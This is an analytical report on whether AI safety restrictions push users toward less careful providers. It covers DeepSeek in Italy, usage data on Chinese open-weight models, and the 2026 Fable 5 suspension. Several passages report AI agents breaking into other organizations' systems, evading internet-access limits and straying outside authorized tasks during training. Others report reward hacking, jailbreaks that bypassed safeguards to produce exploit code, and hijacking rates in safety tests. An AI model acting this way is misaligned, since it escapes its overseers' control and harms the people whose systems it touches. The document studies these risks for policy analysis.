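Most of DeepSeek's growth in Europe in January 2025 would probably have happened even if no AI products had been withheld there. Its app also went to the top of Apple's download chart in the United States, where Google, Meta and Apple had withheld nothing. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that frustrated Europeans chose a less careful supplier.

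Some European organizations may get restricted models indirectly. Banks' large technology suppliers often have privileged access to the most capable models for cybersecurity, according to a European Central Bank report described in Income Magazine's *BCE*. A bank that cannot obtain such a model can still benefit by handing more of its systems to one of these suppliers. The central bank thinks this could make banks more resilient, but it warns of dependence on suppliers that are mostly based outside the EU. About a third of the cyber incidents it examined had come from outside suppliers. In this case, the work moves to a company with better tools, but with the new risk that many banks rely on the same few firms.

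### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's regulator, the Garante, also pursued DeepSeek, the company that stood to gain from displacement. On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Garante asked what personal data the company collected, whether it used them for training and whether it stored them in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

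DeepSeek's reply was an attempt at the regulatory arbitrage that Lancieri and his co-authors describe, since the company sought to serve Italians from China under Chinese rules. OpenAI had objected to the Garante's reasoning in 2023 but negotiated and changed its product within a month. DeepSeek was less careful than OpenAI about data protection, at least in that it was less willing to answer to an Italian regulator. A user who moved from ChatGPT to DeepSeek during a privacy dispute would have ended up with weaker protection.

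The order shows that a regulator can apply the same rule to a foreign rival within days if the rival depends on app stores or wants customers in the country. DeepSeek also became more cooperative. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a separate inquiry into whether the company adequately warned users about false answers, and by January 2026 the authority had accepted DeepSeek's binding commitments to make the warnings clearer.

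The Garante had much less power over the model itself, because R1 is open-weight. Running it privately would even resolve the regulator's concern, because no data would go to China. But it would not resolve concerns about the model's capabilities, because someone who wanted R1 for fraud or hacking could still run it without the app.

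## How widely are Chinese open-weight models used?

By early 2026, Chinese open-weight models were the most downloaded and most adapted in the world, but nobody knows exactly how many people use them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, that users can run an open model on any computer powerful enough, so no single source records all use. Estimates rely on four partial measures: downloads, derivative models, traffic through a routing service, and surveys.

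### What each measure counts

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. One developer can generate hundreds of downloads by running an automatic test that fetches the model each time. The count therefore doesn't show how many people or working products use a model, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* points out. It can also greatly understate use. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one download, and downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, aren't counted.

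A derivative is an existing model that someone has altered, for instance by training it further on legal documents. Derivatives are better evidence than downloads that people are working with a model. But the count includes only published derivatives, and a company that adapts a model for its own product usually keeps the result private.

Routing services such as OpenRouter count the tokens, or fragments of text, that models read and write. These counts are the closest measure of actual use, but each covers only one service's customers.

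Surveys can reach people whom the other measures miss. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that 79 percent of developers use open models, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Only 51 percent of those who use open models get them into a working product, compared with 63 percent for closed models. These figures don't separate Chinese models from others.

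### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed count, covering about 1,500 leading language models released since ChatGPT. Lambert runs the ATOM Project, which campaigns for more American open models and so has an interest in publicizing China's lead, but the data come from Hugging Face and OpenRouter. In March 2025, Chinese models had 97 million cumulative downloads and American models had 177 million. Chinese models moved ahead in late July, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

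China's lead in downloads depends on one company. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or about 82 percent. Without Qwen, the Chinese total would be about 208 million, less than half the 476 million for Meta's Llama. DeepSeek had 128 million in January 2026. Zhipu AI (maker of GLM) and Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) accounted for a very small share of downloads at the end of 2025, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which uses the same data.

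Estimates of China's share vary widely because researchers divide by different totals. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put China's share over the past year at 41 percent. According to *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, that figure covers only large language models, and the American share was 36.5 percent.

| Source | Downloads included | Period | Chinese share (%) | American share (%) |
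|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meinhardt and colleagues | All models on Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1 | 15.8 |
| Hugging Face, DonanımHaber | Large language models | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41 | 36.5 |
| Lambert and Brand (shares calculated from their totals) | About 1,500 leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56 | 35 |

The Stanford brief's total includes image generators and search tools, among other things. The two national shares in the first row add up to only a third because about half of all downloads on Hugging Face are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country. China leads in every row, but its lead in the first row is little more than one percentage point.

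In another report, published in August 2026, Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council.

Alibaba itself reports more than 3 billion downloads of its AI models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) attributes these to the past six months, but CCPIT describes the figure as a cumulative total for all platforms, including ModelScope. CCPIT's version fits the other counts better, since Qwen already had more than 300 million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2025. Rai's article exaggerates the gap by comparing Alibaba's 3 billion with Hugging Face's figures for Google and Meta. By Hugging Face's count alone, Qwen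 still had almost five times as many downloads as Google.

Chinese models made up an even larger share of the base models that developers adapted. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026, again almost entirely because of Qwen. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. Meinhardt and colleagues give 63 percent for September 2025, but they took it from the ATOM Project, so it is not independent confirmation.

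Hugging Face counted about 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in March 2026 and 151,448 in August, a figure that Constellation Research quotes. The count passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn report. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, which may partly reflect a looser definition. Hugging Face's own March count rose above 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name.

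### Share of actual use

Lambert and Brand also found that the Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter gave them figures for only the ten most-used open models each month, so the share excludes the use of less-used models.

More importantly, the 72.7 percent figure leaves out closed models such as Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Open models handled roughly a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, according to Mozilla figures reported by Tech.eu. If Chinese models handled 72.7 percent of that third, they had about 24 percent of all traffic on the service. Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie* puts the Chinese share of worldwide AI use at nearly 30 percent, but that figure also comes from OpenRouter's data.

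The Chinese share of OpenRouter's traffic has probably grown since. By the summer of 2026, the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked seventh, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. In July, 77 percent of traffic went to models other than the four leading American laboratories' closed models, but that figure includes American and European open models as well as Chinese ones.

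OpenRouter's customers are unusual because most are programmers who want to compare models and switch between them easily. OpenRouter's data leave out people who use the ChatGPT or DeepSeek apps, businesses such as banks that have their own contracts with Anthropic, and anyone who runs a private copy of DeepSeek's model. On Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026. Even if all of those models had been Chinese, the Chinese share would have been under a third, so OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to what other developers use.

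The figures for individual companies are less stable than the national totals. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 75.6 percent in June 2025 to 31.1 percent the following January. By then, a model that Xiaomi had released in December had 27.2 percent. Lambert and Brand argue that downloads are a reasonable guide because the other measures show the same trends, but that is true only at the national level. Among companies, Qwen dominates downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi together had most of the tokens processed by Chinese models.

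No comparable measurement exists for AI use worldwide. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots through apps that none of these sources track, so the Chinese open-weight share of all use could be well below the share on OpenRouter.

### Who the users are

Many users of Chinese open-weight models are probably in China. Hugging Face found that people typically use models most in the region that produced them, partly because those models handle the local language best. Its download figures may understate use in China, since Chinese developers can also get the models from ModelScope.

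Governments have adopted Chinese models too. Singapore's national AI programme is building its flagship model on Qwen, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

Huawei markets cloud services in Africa that include DeepSeek, and Alibaba sells Qwen to businesses in Africa and Southeast Asia through its cloud platform. The availability of these models doesn't show how many Africans use them. Clubic describes broad uptake in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, where American services can require credit cards and subscriptions that many people lack, but it gives no figures for any of these regions.

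American companies often use Chinese models inside products with American names. Cursor, whose software helps programmers write code, built its Composer model by further training a large Chinese one, according to Interconnects. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, also runs on Chinese open-weight models. Customers of a product like Composer may not know they are using a Chinese model, and the product can have many users while adding almost nothing to the count of downloads or published derivatives.

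Large European companies could well prefer a European supplier, even while individual developers download Qwen. Clubic cites an industry estimate that 72 percent of such companies deploying an open model would choose Mistral Large, a French model. The estimate deserves little weight because the article doesn't say who made it or how.

Academic researchers rely heavily on open-weight models. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网科技. A researcher studying how a model works internally needs its parameters, which the makers of closed models don't release.

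### How much of this use involves dangerous capabilities?

Among models whose makers declare a size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for about 1 percent, according to theCUBE Research. Many of the small models cannot write text. The most downloaded model in July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255 million downloads in the snapshot that Friedman analysed in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare their meanings.

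Even though Lambert and Brand left out such tools, about three quarters of the downloads they counted were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Qwen's lead depends on these small models. In February 2026, six small models from its Qwen3 series had as many downloads as OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. A small model can write a convincing scam message, but it is much less useful to someone planning a sophisticated cyberattack.

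The picture changes for the largest models, those with more than 250 billion parameters. By late May 2026, the ten most downloaded had about 119 million downloads between them. A single Qwen model with two billion parameters had 207 million. Eight of the ten large models were Chinese, and they accounted for nearly four fifths of the group's downloads:

| Model | Developer | Downloads (millions) |
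|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Meta | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 16.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 8.8 |
| GLM-5-FP8 | Zhipu AI | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Meta | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 3.8 |

In the next size class down, between 100 and 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as the next most downloaded model. People who want a fairly large model that no provider can monitor therefore also have an American option.

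Downloads understate the use of large models because few users own the hardware to run one, and most send their requests to a hosting company that downloaded the model once. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, accounted for more than a quarter of open-model tokens on OpenRouter without a matching number of downloads. Token counts are a better measure of how much capable models are used, and they indicate that Chinese models do a lot of the work that programmers give to large open models.

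The gap between these models and the best closed ones varies by task. In Hugging Face's autumn report, leading open models reached scores similar to those of closed models on some tests two to five months later. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 percent of the problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent, and the best model solved 74 percent. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. Most of the other open models scored below 10 percent.

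Skill at software engineering carries over to finding and exploiting software flaws, so the first test suggests that the strongest Chinese open models could already help a capable hacker. The second gives some reason to think they would help less with dangerous biology. But neither test measures misuse directly, and a model that does poorly at a whole research task can still answer the one question an expert is stuck on.

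The number of users matters for harms that add up, such as fraud, but much less for a catastrophe that one skilled group could cause with one copy. GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads soon after its release in September 2026, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, but we can't tell from that figure whether a download came from a hostile intelligence agency or a university running automatic tests. A much stronger open-weight model could change the risk of a catastrophe a great deal even if only a few thousand people downloaded it, while another hundred million downloads of a two-billion-parameter Qwen model would hardly change it.

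## Did restrictions cause the shift to less careful providers?

Chinese open-weight models gained users rapidly in 2025 and 2026, while American companies and the US government were restricting access to some leading American models. The displacement objection concerns only the part of that growth that the restrictions caused. Nobody can observe how many people would have chosen Qwen or GLM without the restrictions, but we can get a rough idea by examining other explanations for the growth and comparing usage just before and after a provider cut people off.

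Displacement is shown if there are records of users or work moving to a less careful developer and evidence linking the move to a restriction. It is plausible if the circumstances fit but nobody has measured a move, and not shown if there is no good sign of one. A switch to another American laboratory counts as displacement only if that laboratory has weaker safeguards.

### Other reasons for the growth

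Most of the growth in downloads would probably have happened without the restrictions. Small models account for most downloads, and American developers were not withholding models of that size for safety reasons. Growth has also followed new products. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a traffic study on a personal website, quotes figures from the research organization RAND that put the Chinese share of the world market at 3 percent before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and 13 percent within two months. No American provider had cut off its customers just before that increase.

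Price is an obvious cause of the shift. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, gives the cleanest price comparison. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a widely used index of model quality, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its AI use to GLM and Kimi, and its chief executive said in June 2026 that this and other steps had cut its AI spending nearly in half. But prices per token exaggerate the saving. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

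Few serious customers choose a model for its price alone, but by 2026 many low-priced models were also good. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, a republished Nikkei article, reports that GLM-5.2 ranked fifth of about 500 models in a test with roughly 9,000 problems. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Fortune (2026) that "the open frontier is becoming increasingly Chinese-built."

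Customers also like being able to alter a model and run it themselves. Luong found that Chinese laboratories released more models under unrestrictive licences in 2025 than American ones did. According to Luong, American companies keep their models closed mainly to protect trade secrets. Those companies would have kept their models closed, and lost the same customers, even if they had never worried about safety. If a company instead keeps its parameters private to prevent misuse, it is restricting itself, and a customer who chooses Qwen because he needs the parameters could count as displaced.

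Meta's retreat from open models raises the same question about motive. Its Llama family was the main American alternative until 2025. Luong cites reports from the middle and end of that year that Meta might keep its next flagship private, and Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable parameters. Chinese models had already passed American ones in total downloads by late July 2025, so Meta's retreat probably widened their lead rather than created it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about what it released openly. But one of the reports Luong cites described a commercial decision to compete directly with OpenAI. Developers who left Llama for Qwen count as displaced only to the extent that Zuckerberg's explanation is true.

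The Chinese state also helped. Some provinces offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half, and the government subsidizes customers' use of models. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 to 337, while the American number rose from 213 to 622. The timing fits the policy, but commercial competition could also explain the growth. Data centres in the provinces with cheap power were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, so the electricity subsidy may have achieved little. Luong leaves open whether Chinese laboratories released open models by choice or because American export controls limited their supply of chips. If the controls were a cause, an American restriction did contribute to the growth, but it restricted Chinese developers, not cautious American ones.

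No study has measured how much each of these causes contributed to the growth. Restrictions probably explain little of the total growth, but they could explain more of the growth in demanding programming and security work, where American providers refuse requests or withdraw models.

### Two exclusions of Chinese customers

OpenAI never officially offered its services in China. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that Chinese developers accessed its models through VPNs or its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use a model. That month OpenAI announced that it would block API traffic from China and other unsupported places from 9 July. ChinaTalk's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* predicted that the block would mainly affect developers whose apps ran on OpenAI's models and laboratories that trained their own models on OpenAI's outputs.

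Chinese rivals competed for these customers within days. According to TechNode (2024), Baidu offered anyone who switched as many free tokens as they had been using at OpenAI, and Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens. Zhipu AI and two other start-ups also made offers. These companies clearly expected customers to move, but the number who did is unknown. China already had more than 200 home-grown models, and a price war in May had made many of them very cheap, so some customers would have switched without the block. Developers who spoke to the state-run Global Times in July expected little effect on the industry.

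Some customers could also keep using OpenAI's models. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft invited Chinese developers to switch to its own cloud service, which sells those models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure*. Three customers confirmed that they still had access. Developers who accepted were using the same models from another American company. Other customers plausibly moved to Chinese providers, but nobody has measured how many did.

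In September 2025 Anthropic, which did not serve China either, extended its exclusion to companies anywhere that were more than half owned by Chinese companies. Zhipu again advertised free tokens and a cheaper programming subscription to customers who switched. It is again plausible that the restriction led customers to switch, but neither company has published usage figures that would show how many did, and the Chinese share of traffic on OpenRouter was already rising fast.

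Some of the excluded companies may not have left. KrASIA reports that in a letter to American senators in June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had discovered. If the accusation is correct, people working for one of China's biggest companies were still sending Claude large numbers of requests nine months after the new rule. Like the Italians who reached ChatGPT through VPNs, they would have evaded the restriction instead of switching to another provider.

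### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case, because a government order removed a leading model from every customer at once, and the model returned less than three weeks later. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, it received a Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees and those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone.

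The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was too minor to justify withdrawing a commercial model. It later said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the suspension did not delay attackers who wanted that particular help, because they could already get it from other models.

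The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter to block the technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Customers got the model back on 1 July.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Claude's programming tool can label a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, with the model that helped with it. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3 percent of these programmers' labelled pull requests had its label. During the suspension, 74.6 percent were labelled with Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Most of the switching Hua could see was therefore to another model from the same company.

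However, a programmer who left for GLM would have stopped producing Claude labels and dropped out of that percentage. Of all the pull requests these programmers opened, 6.7 percent carried a Claude label before Fable 5's release, 16.5 percent in the three days when it was new, and 6.7 percent during the suspension. The programmers also opened slightly more pull requests per day during the suspension than before the release, 5.0 against 4.8. These figures fit a return to old habits better than a mass departure from Claude, although labelling is voluntary and could have changed for other reasons.

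*Quantitative Analysis* used daily data from OpenRouter to count the tokens that customers sent to each company's models. It concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's share, but its own weekly figures give only weak support for that:

| Share of tokens (%) | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Zhipu AI (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
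| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

GLM's zeros are wrong, because the same article's daily data show an older GLM model processing about 63 billion tokens a day, or between 1 and 2 percent of traffic. Even if the zeros were right, the five Chinese companies' combined share fell from 67.6 to 65.8 percent during the suspension. GLM gained more share than Anthropic lost, but the other Chinese companies together also lost more than Anthropic did.

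The daily figures also fit the launch of GLM-5.2 better than the loss of Fable 5. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the suspension, traffic to GLM was 50 billion tokens, below its earlier average. It jumped to 262 billion the next day, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and settled at about 330 billion. The suspension may still have made people more willing to try the new model, and Zhipu tried to exploit it. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the company's statement that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment." Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30 percent that Monday, but it had also just released the new model, so the rise can't be attributed to the suspension alone.

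How much traffic Anthropic lost depends on how much it would otherwise have had. Its traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of the launch and the suspension to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, which was still more than in the week before Fable 5 launched. But total traffic on OpenRouter was growing. If Anthropic had kept its 19.1 percent share from the first week of June, it would have processed about half a trillion more tokens in the last week. If it had kept its 20.7 percent share from launch week, it would have processed about a trillion more. GLM's weekly traffic grew by roughly 1.8 trillion tokens over the same two weeks. Even if all of Anthropic's missing tokens went to GLM, they would explain only between a quarter and just over half of that growth. It's possible that none of them did, because OpenAI and Xiaomi were also gaining traffic.

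KrASIA's article attributes a surge in the use of Chinese models to the controls. These models processed 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the figure for the end of May. The weekly figures above suggest that roughly half of this increase had come by 8 June, before Fable 5's release. The data also don't show which customers were American, despite the article's headline.

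Some people therefore plausibly switched to a less careful provider during the suspension, but probably not many. After only three days, few companies had had time to build Fable 5 into their products, and Opus 4.8 was good enough for most of the work. Hua found that the programmers' changes were accepted into projects about as often without Fable 5 as with it. A longer suspension, or one that removed Anthropic's older models as well, could have driven away many more people.

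The June restriction may also have changed customers' later decisions. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to explore alternatives such as Mistral, Cohere and capable Chinese models. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* also reported new doubts about the reliability of American AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls and cybersecurity, treats open-weight models as a hedge against losing a closed one, and advises governments to keep lawfully obtained copies. A bank that follows this advice may start using an open-weight model even if nobody ever cuts it off again. That switch would result from the June restriction but would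 not appear in data from June.

Some customers probably moved, or considered moving, to other American companies. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence. Like the EU's turn to OpenAI, such a move would not support the objection.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of a customer leaving over a safety restriction. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic refused to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Entrepreneur Loop's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5* reports that a federal judge temporarily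 blocked both measures on 26 March, and that the case was still unresolved in June.

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the break. It said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already agreed to any lawful use of its models. If OpenAI's limits are as strong as it says, work that moved to OpenAI did not go to a less careful supplier, but work that moved to xAI may have.

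Anthropic restricted only two uses and was willing to keep selling Claude for everything else. The government chose to move that other work, such as summarizing documents, to another supplier, where it is no more dangerous. The relevant leakage rate is the share of the refused surveillance and weapons work that another company's model now does. The Pentagon has not published that share, and it is hard to find out because the contracts are classified. It is well established that the government changed suppliers, but only plausible that the dangerous work moved to another company's model.

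The dispute also drew some customers to Anthropic. Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend, as some people dropped ChatGPT in protest. A cautious developer that loses business by refusing one customer can therefore regain some of it from others who approve of the refusal.

### Pauses in training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their own work after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then shelved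 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters.

A pause in training gives customers no immediate reason to leave, because the existing products still work. Both companies also kept releasing new ones. Hua's list of Claude upgrades includes Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Customers waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra could keep using its predecessor.

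Rivals may have gained some time, but estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones already vary by months, so a two-week change would be hard to detect. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in September, soon after a pause, but a new model takes months to prepare, so the timing is little evidence of the pause's effect. If OpenAI's delays helped anyone, the benefit would appear in models released several months later, when many other things would also have changed.

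No one has published a count of staff who moved between laboratories during these months. A researcher who wants to train the largest models might leave a company that stops for a year, but few would change jobs over a two-week pause. Neither the pauses nor the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra has been shown to shift users, staff or technical leadership to other developers. The second OpenAI pause would be a better test if it turned out to be much longer than the first.

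### Has any laboratory moved country?

No leading AI laboratory has publicly moved its headquarters or main research to another country to escape safety rules. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and the company has since opened offices in the EU. California passed a safety law for the most advanced models in September 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco. The law mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so their staying is weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban on large training runs.

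Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked the move to US limits on investment in Chinese AI and to US-China tensions, not to safety rules. Leaving also made it easier to work with American suppliers, since Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China. The restrictions may therefore have led a developer to leave China.

Relocation might appear first in new data centres, because the carbon-pricing studies found that rules affected companies' new investments more than their existing plants. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, where money and electricity are plentiful. The United States had no federal law limiting the training of advanced models, so the companies had little regulation to avoid by building abroad. No one has shown that safety rules have caused laboratories to move, but so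 far no government has imposed rules strict enough to make moving worthwhile.

### What data would give a leakage rate

None of these cases yields a leakage rate. The usage data count tokens or downloads for each model, but not what the same customer did before and after losing access. A usable estimate would follow people who lost a model and compare them with similar people who had not been using it:

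λ = (extra use of less careful providers) ÷ (lost use of the cautious provider),

where both quantities are measured relative to the comparison group. Suppose people who lost Claude each sent it 100 fewer requests a week than the comparison group's trend would predict. Their requests to GLM rose by 30, but the comparison group's also rose by 20 because GLM had released a better model. Only 10 of the 30 requests are displacement, so the leakage rate is 10 percent. Anyone who credited all of GLM's growth to the restriction would get 30 percent.

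OpenRouter already has much of this information for the Fable 5 suspension. It could compare accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with accounts that used only Opus 4.8, and publish the totals without naming anyone. This comparison would miss people who switched to running a model on their own machines. Researchers could cover some of those people, as well as users of ordinary chatbot apps, by recording the AI use of a panel of volunteers. Brown and colleagues used a similar panel to study pornography laws.

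Estimating leakage among dangerous users is harder, since few of them would volunteer for a panel. AI companies could compare the accounts they ban for misuse, in a form that protects other customers' privacy, to see whether the same people reappear on other services. Companies that host open-weight models would have to take part, because otherwise the comparison would cover only the careful providers. Evidence about people who run downloaded models privately would have to come from investigators who seize their computers or find traces of a model in an attack.

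## Are the developers who gain really less careful?

Displacement makes a restriction backfire only if the hazard ratio, ρ, is above 1. Each type of harm needs its own estimate of ρ because a company can be careful about one harm and careless about another. The security start-up Gray Swan published independent tests of leading models in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading; the attacks succeeded in 2.3 percent of cases. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had one of the worst results for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work. It did this in 62.8 percent of cases. A single rating for Google would hide that difference, and a single rating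 for all American or all Chinese AI would hide much more.

### Malicious requests and hijacked agents

The most detailed comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published tests of three DeepSeek models alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. The American models responded to 8 percent.

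CAISI also tested hijacking. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Hijacking usually harms the customer. An honest business can therefore be harmed by switching to a model that is easier to hijack, whereas a model's compliance with malicious requests matters only when dangerous people use it.

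If each answered request or hijacked agent does equal damage, both results put ρ at about 12. That figure was out of date within a year, at least for one Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), refused most of 30 malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

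| Chinese model | CAISI's results published | Malicious requests | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Answered 94%, against 8% for American models | 12 times as likely |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No result | No result |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Refused most questions about hacking, but no exploit-writing tasks | No success with public attacks |
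| Kimi K3 (with Britain's AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | Attempted offensive cyber tasks | No result |

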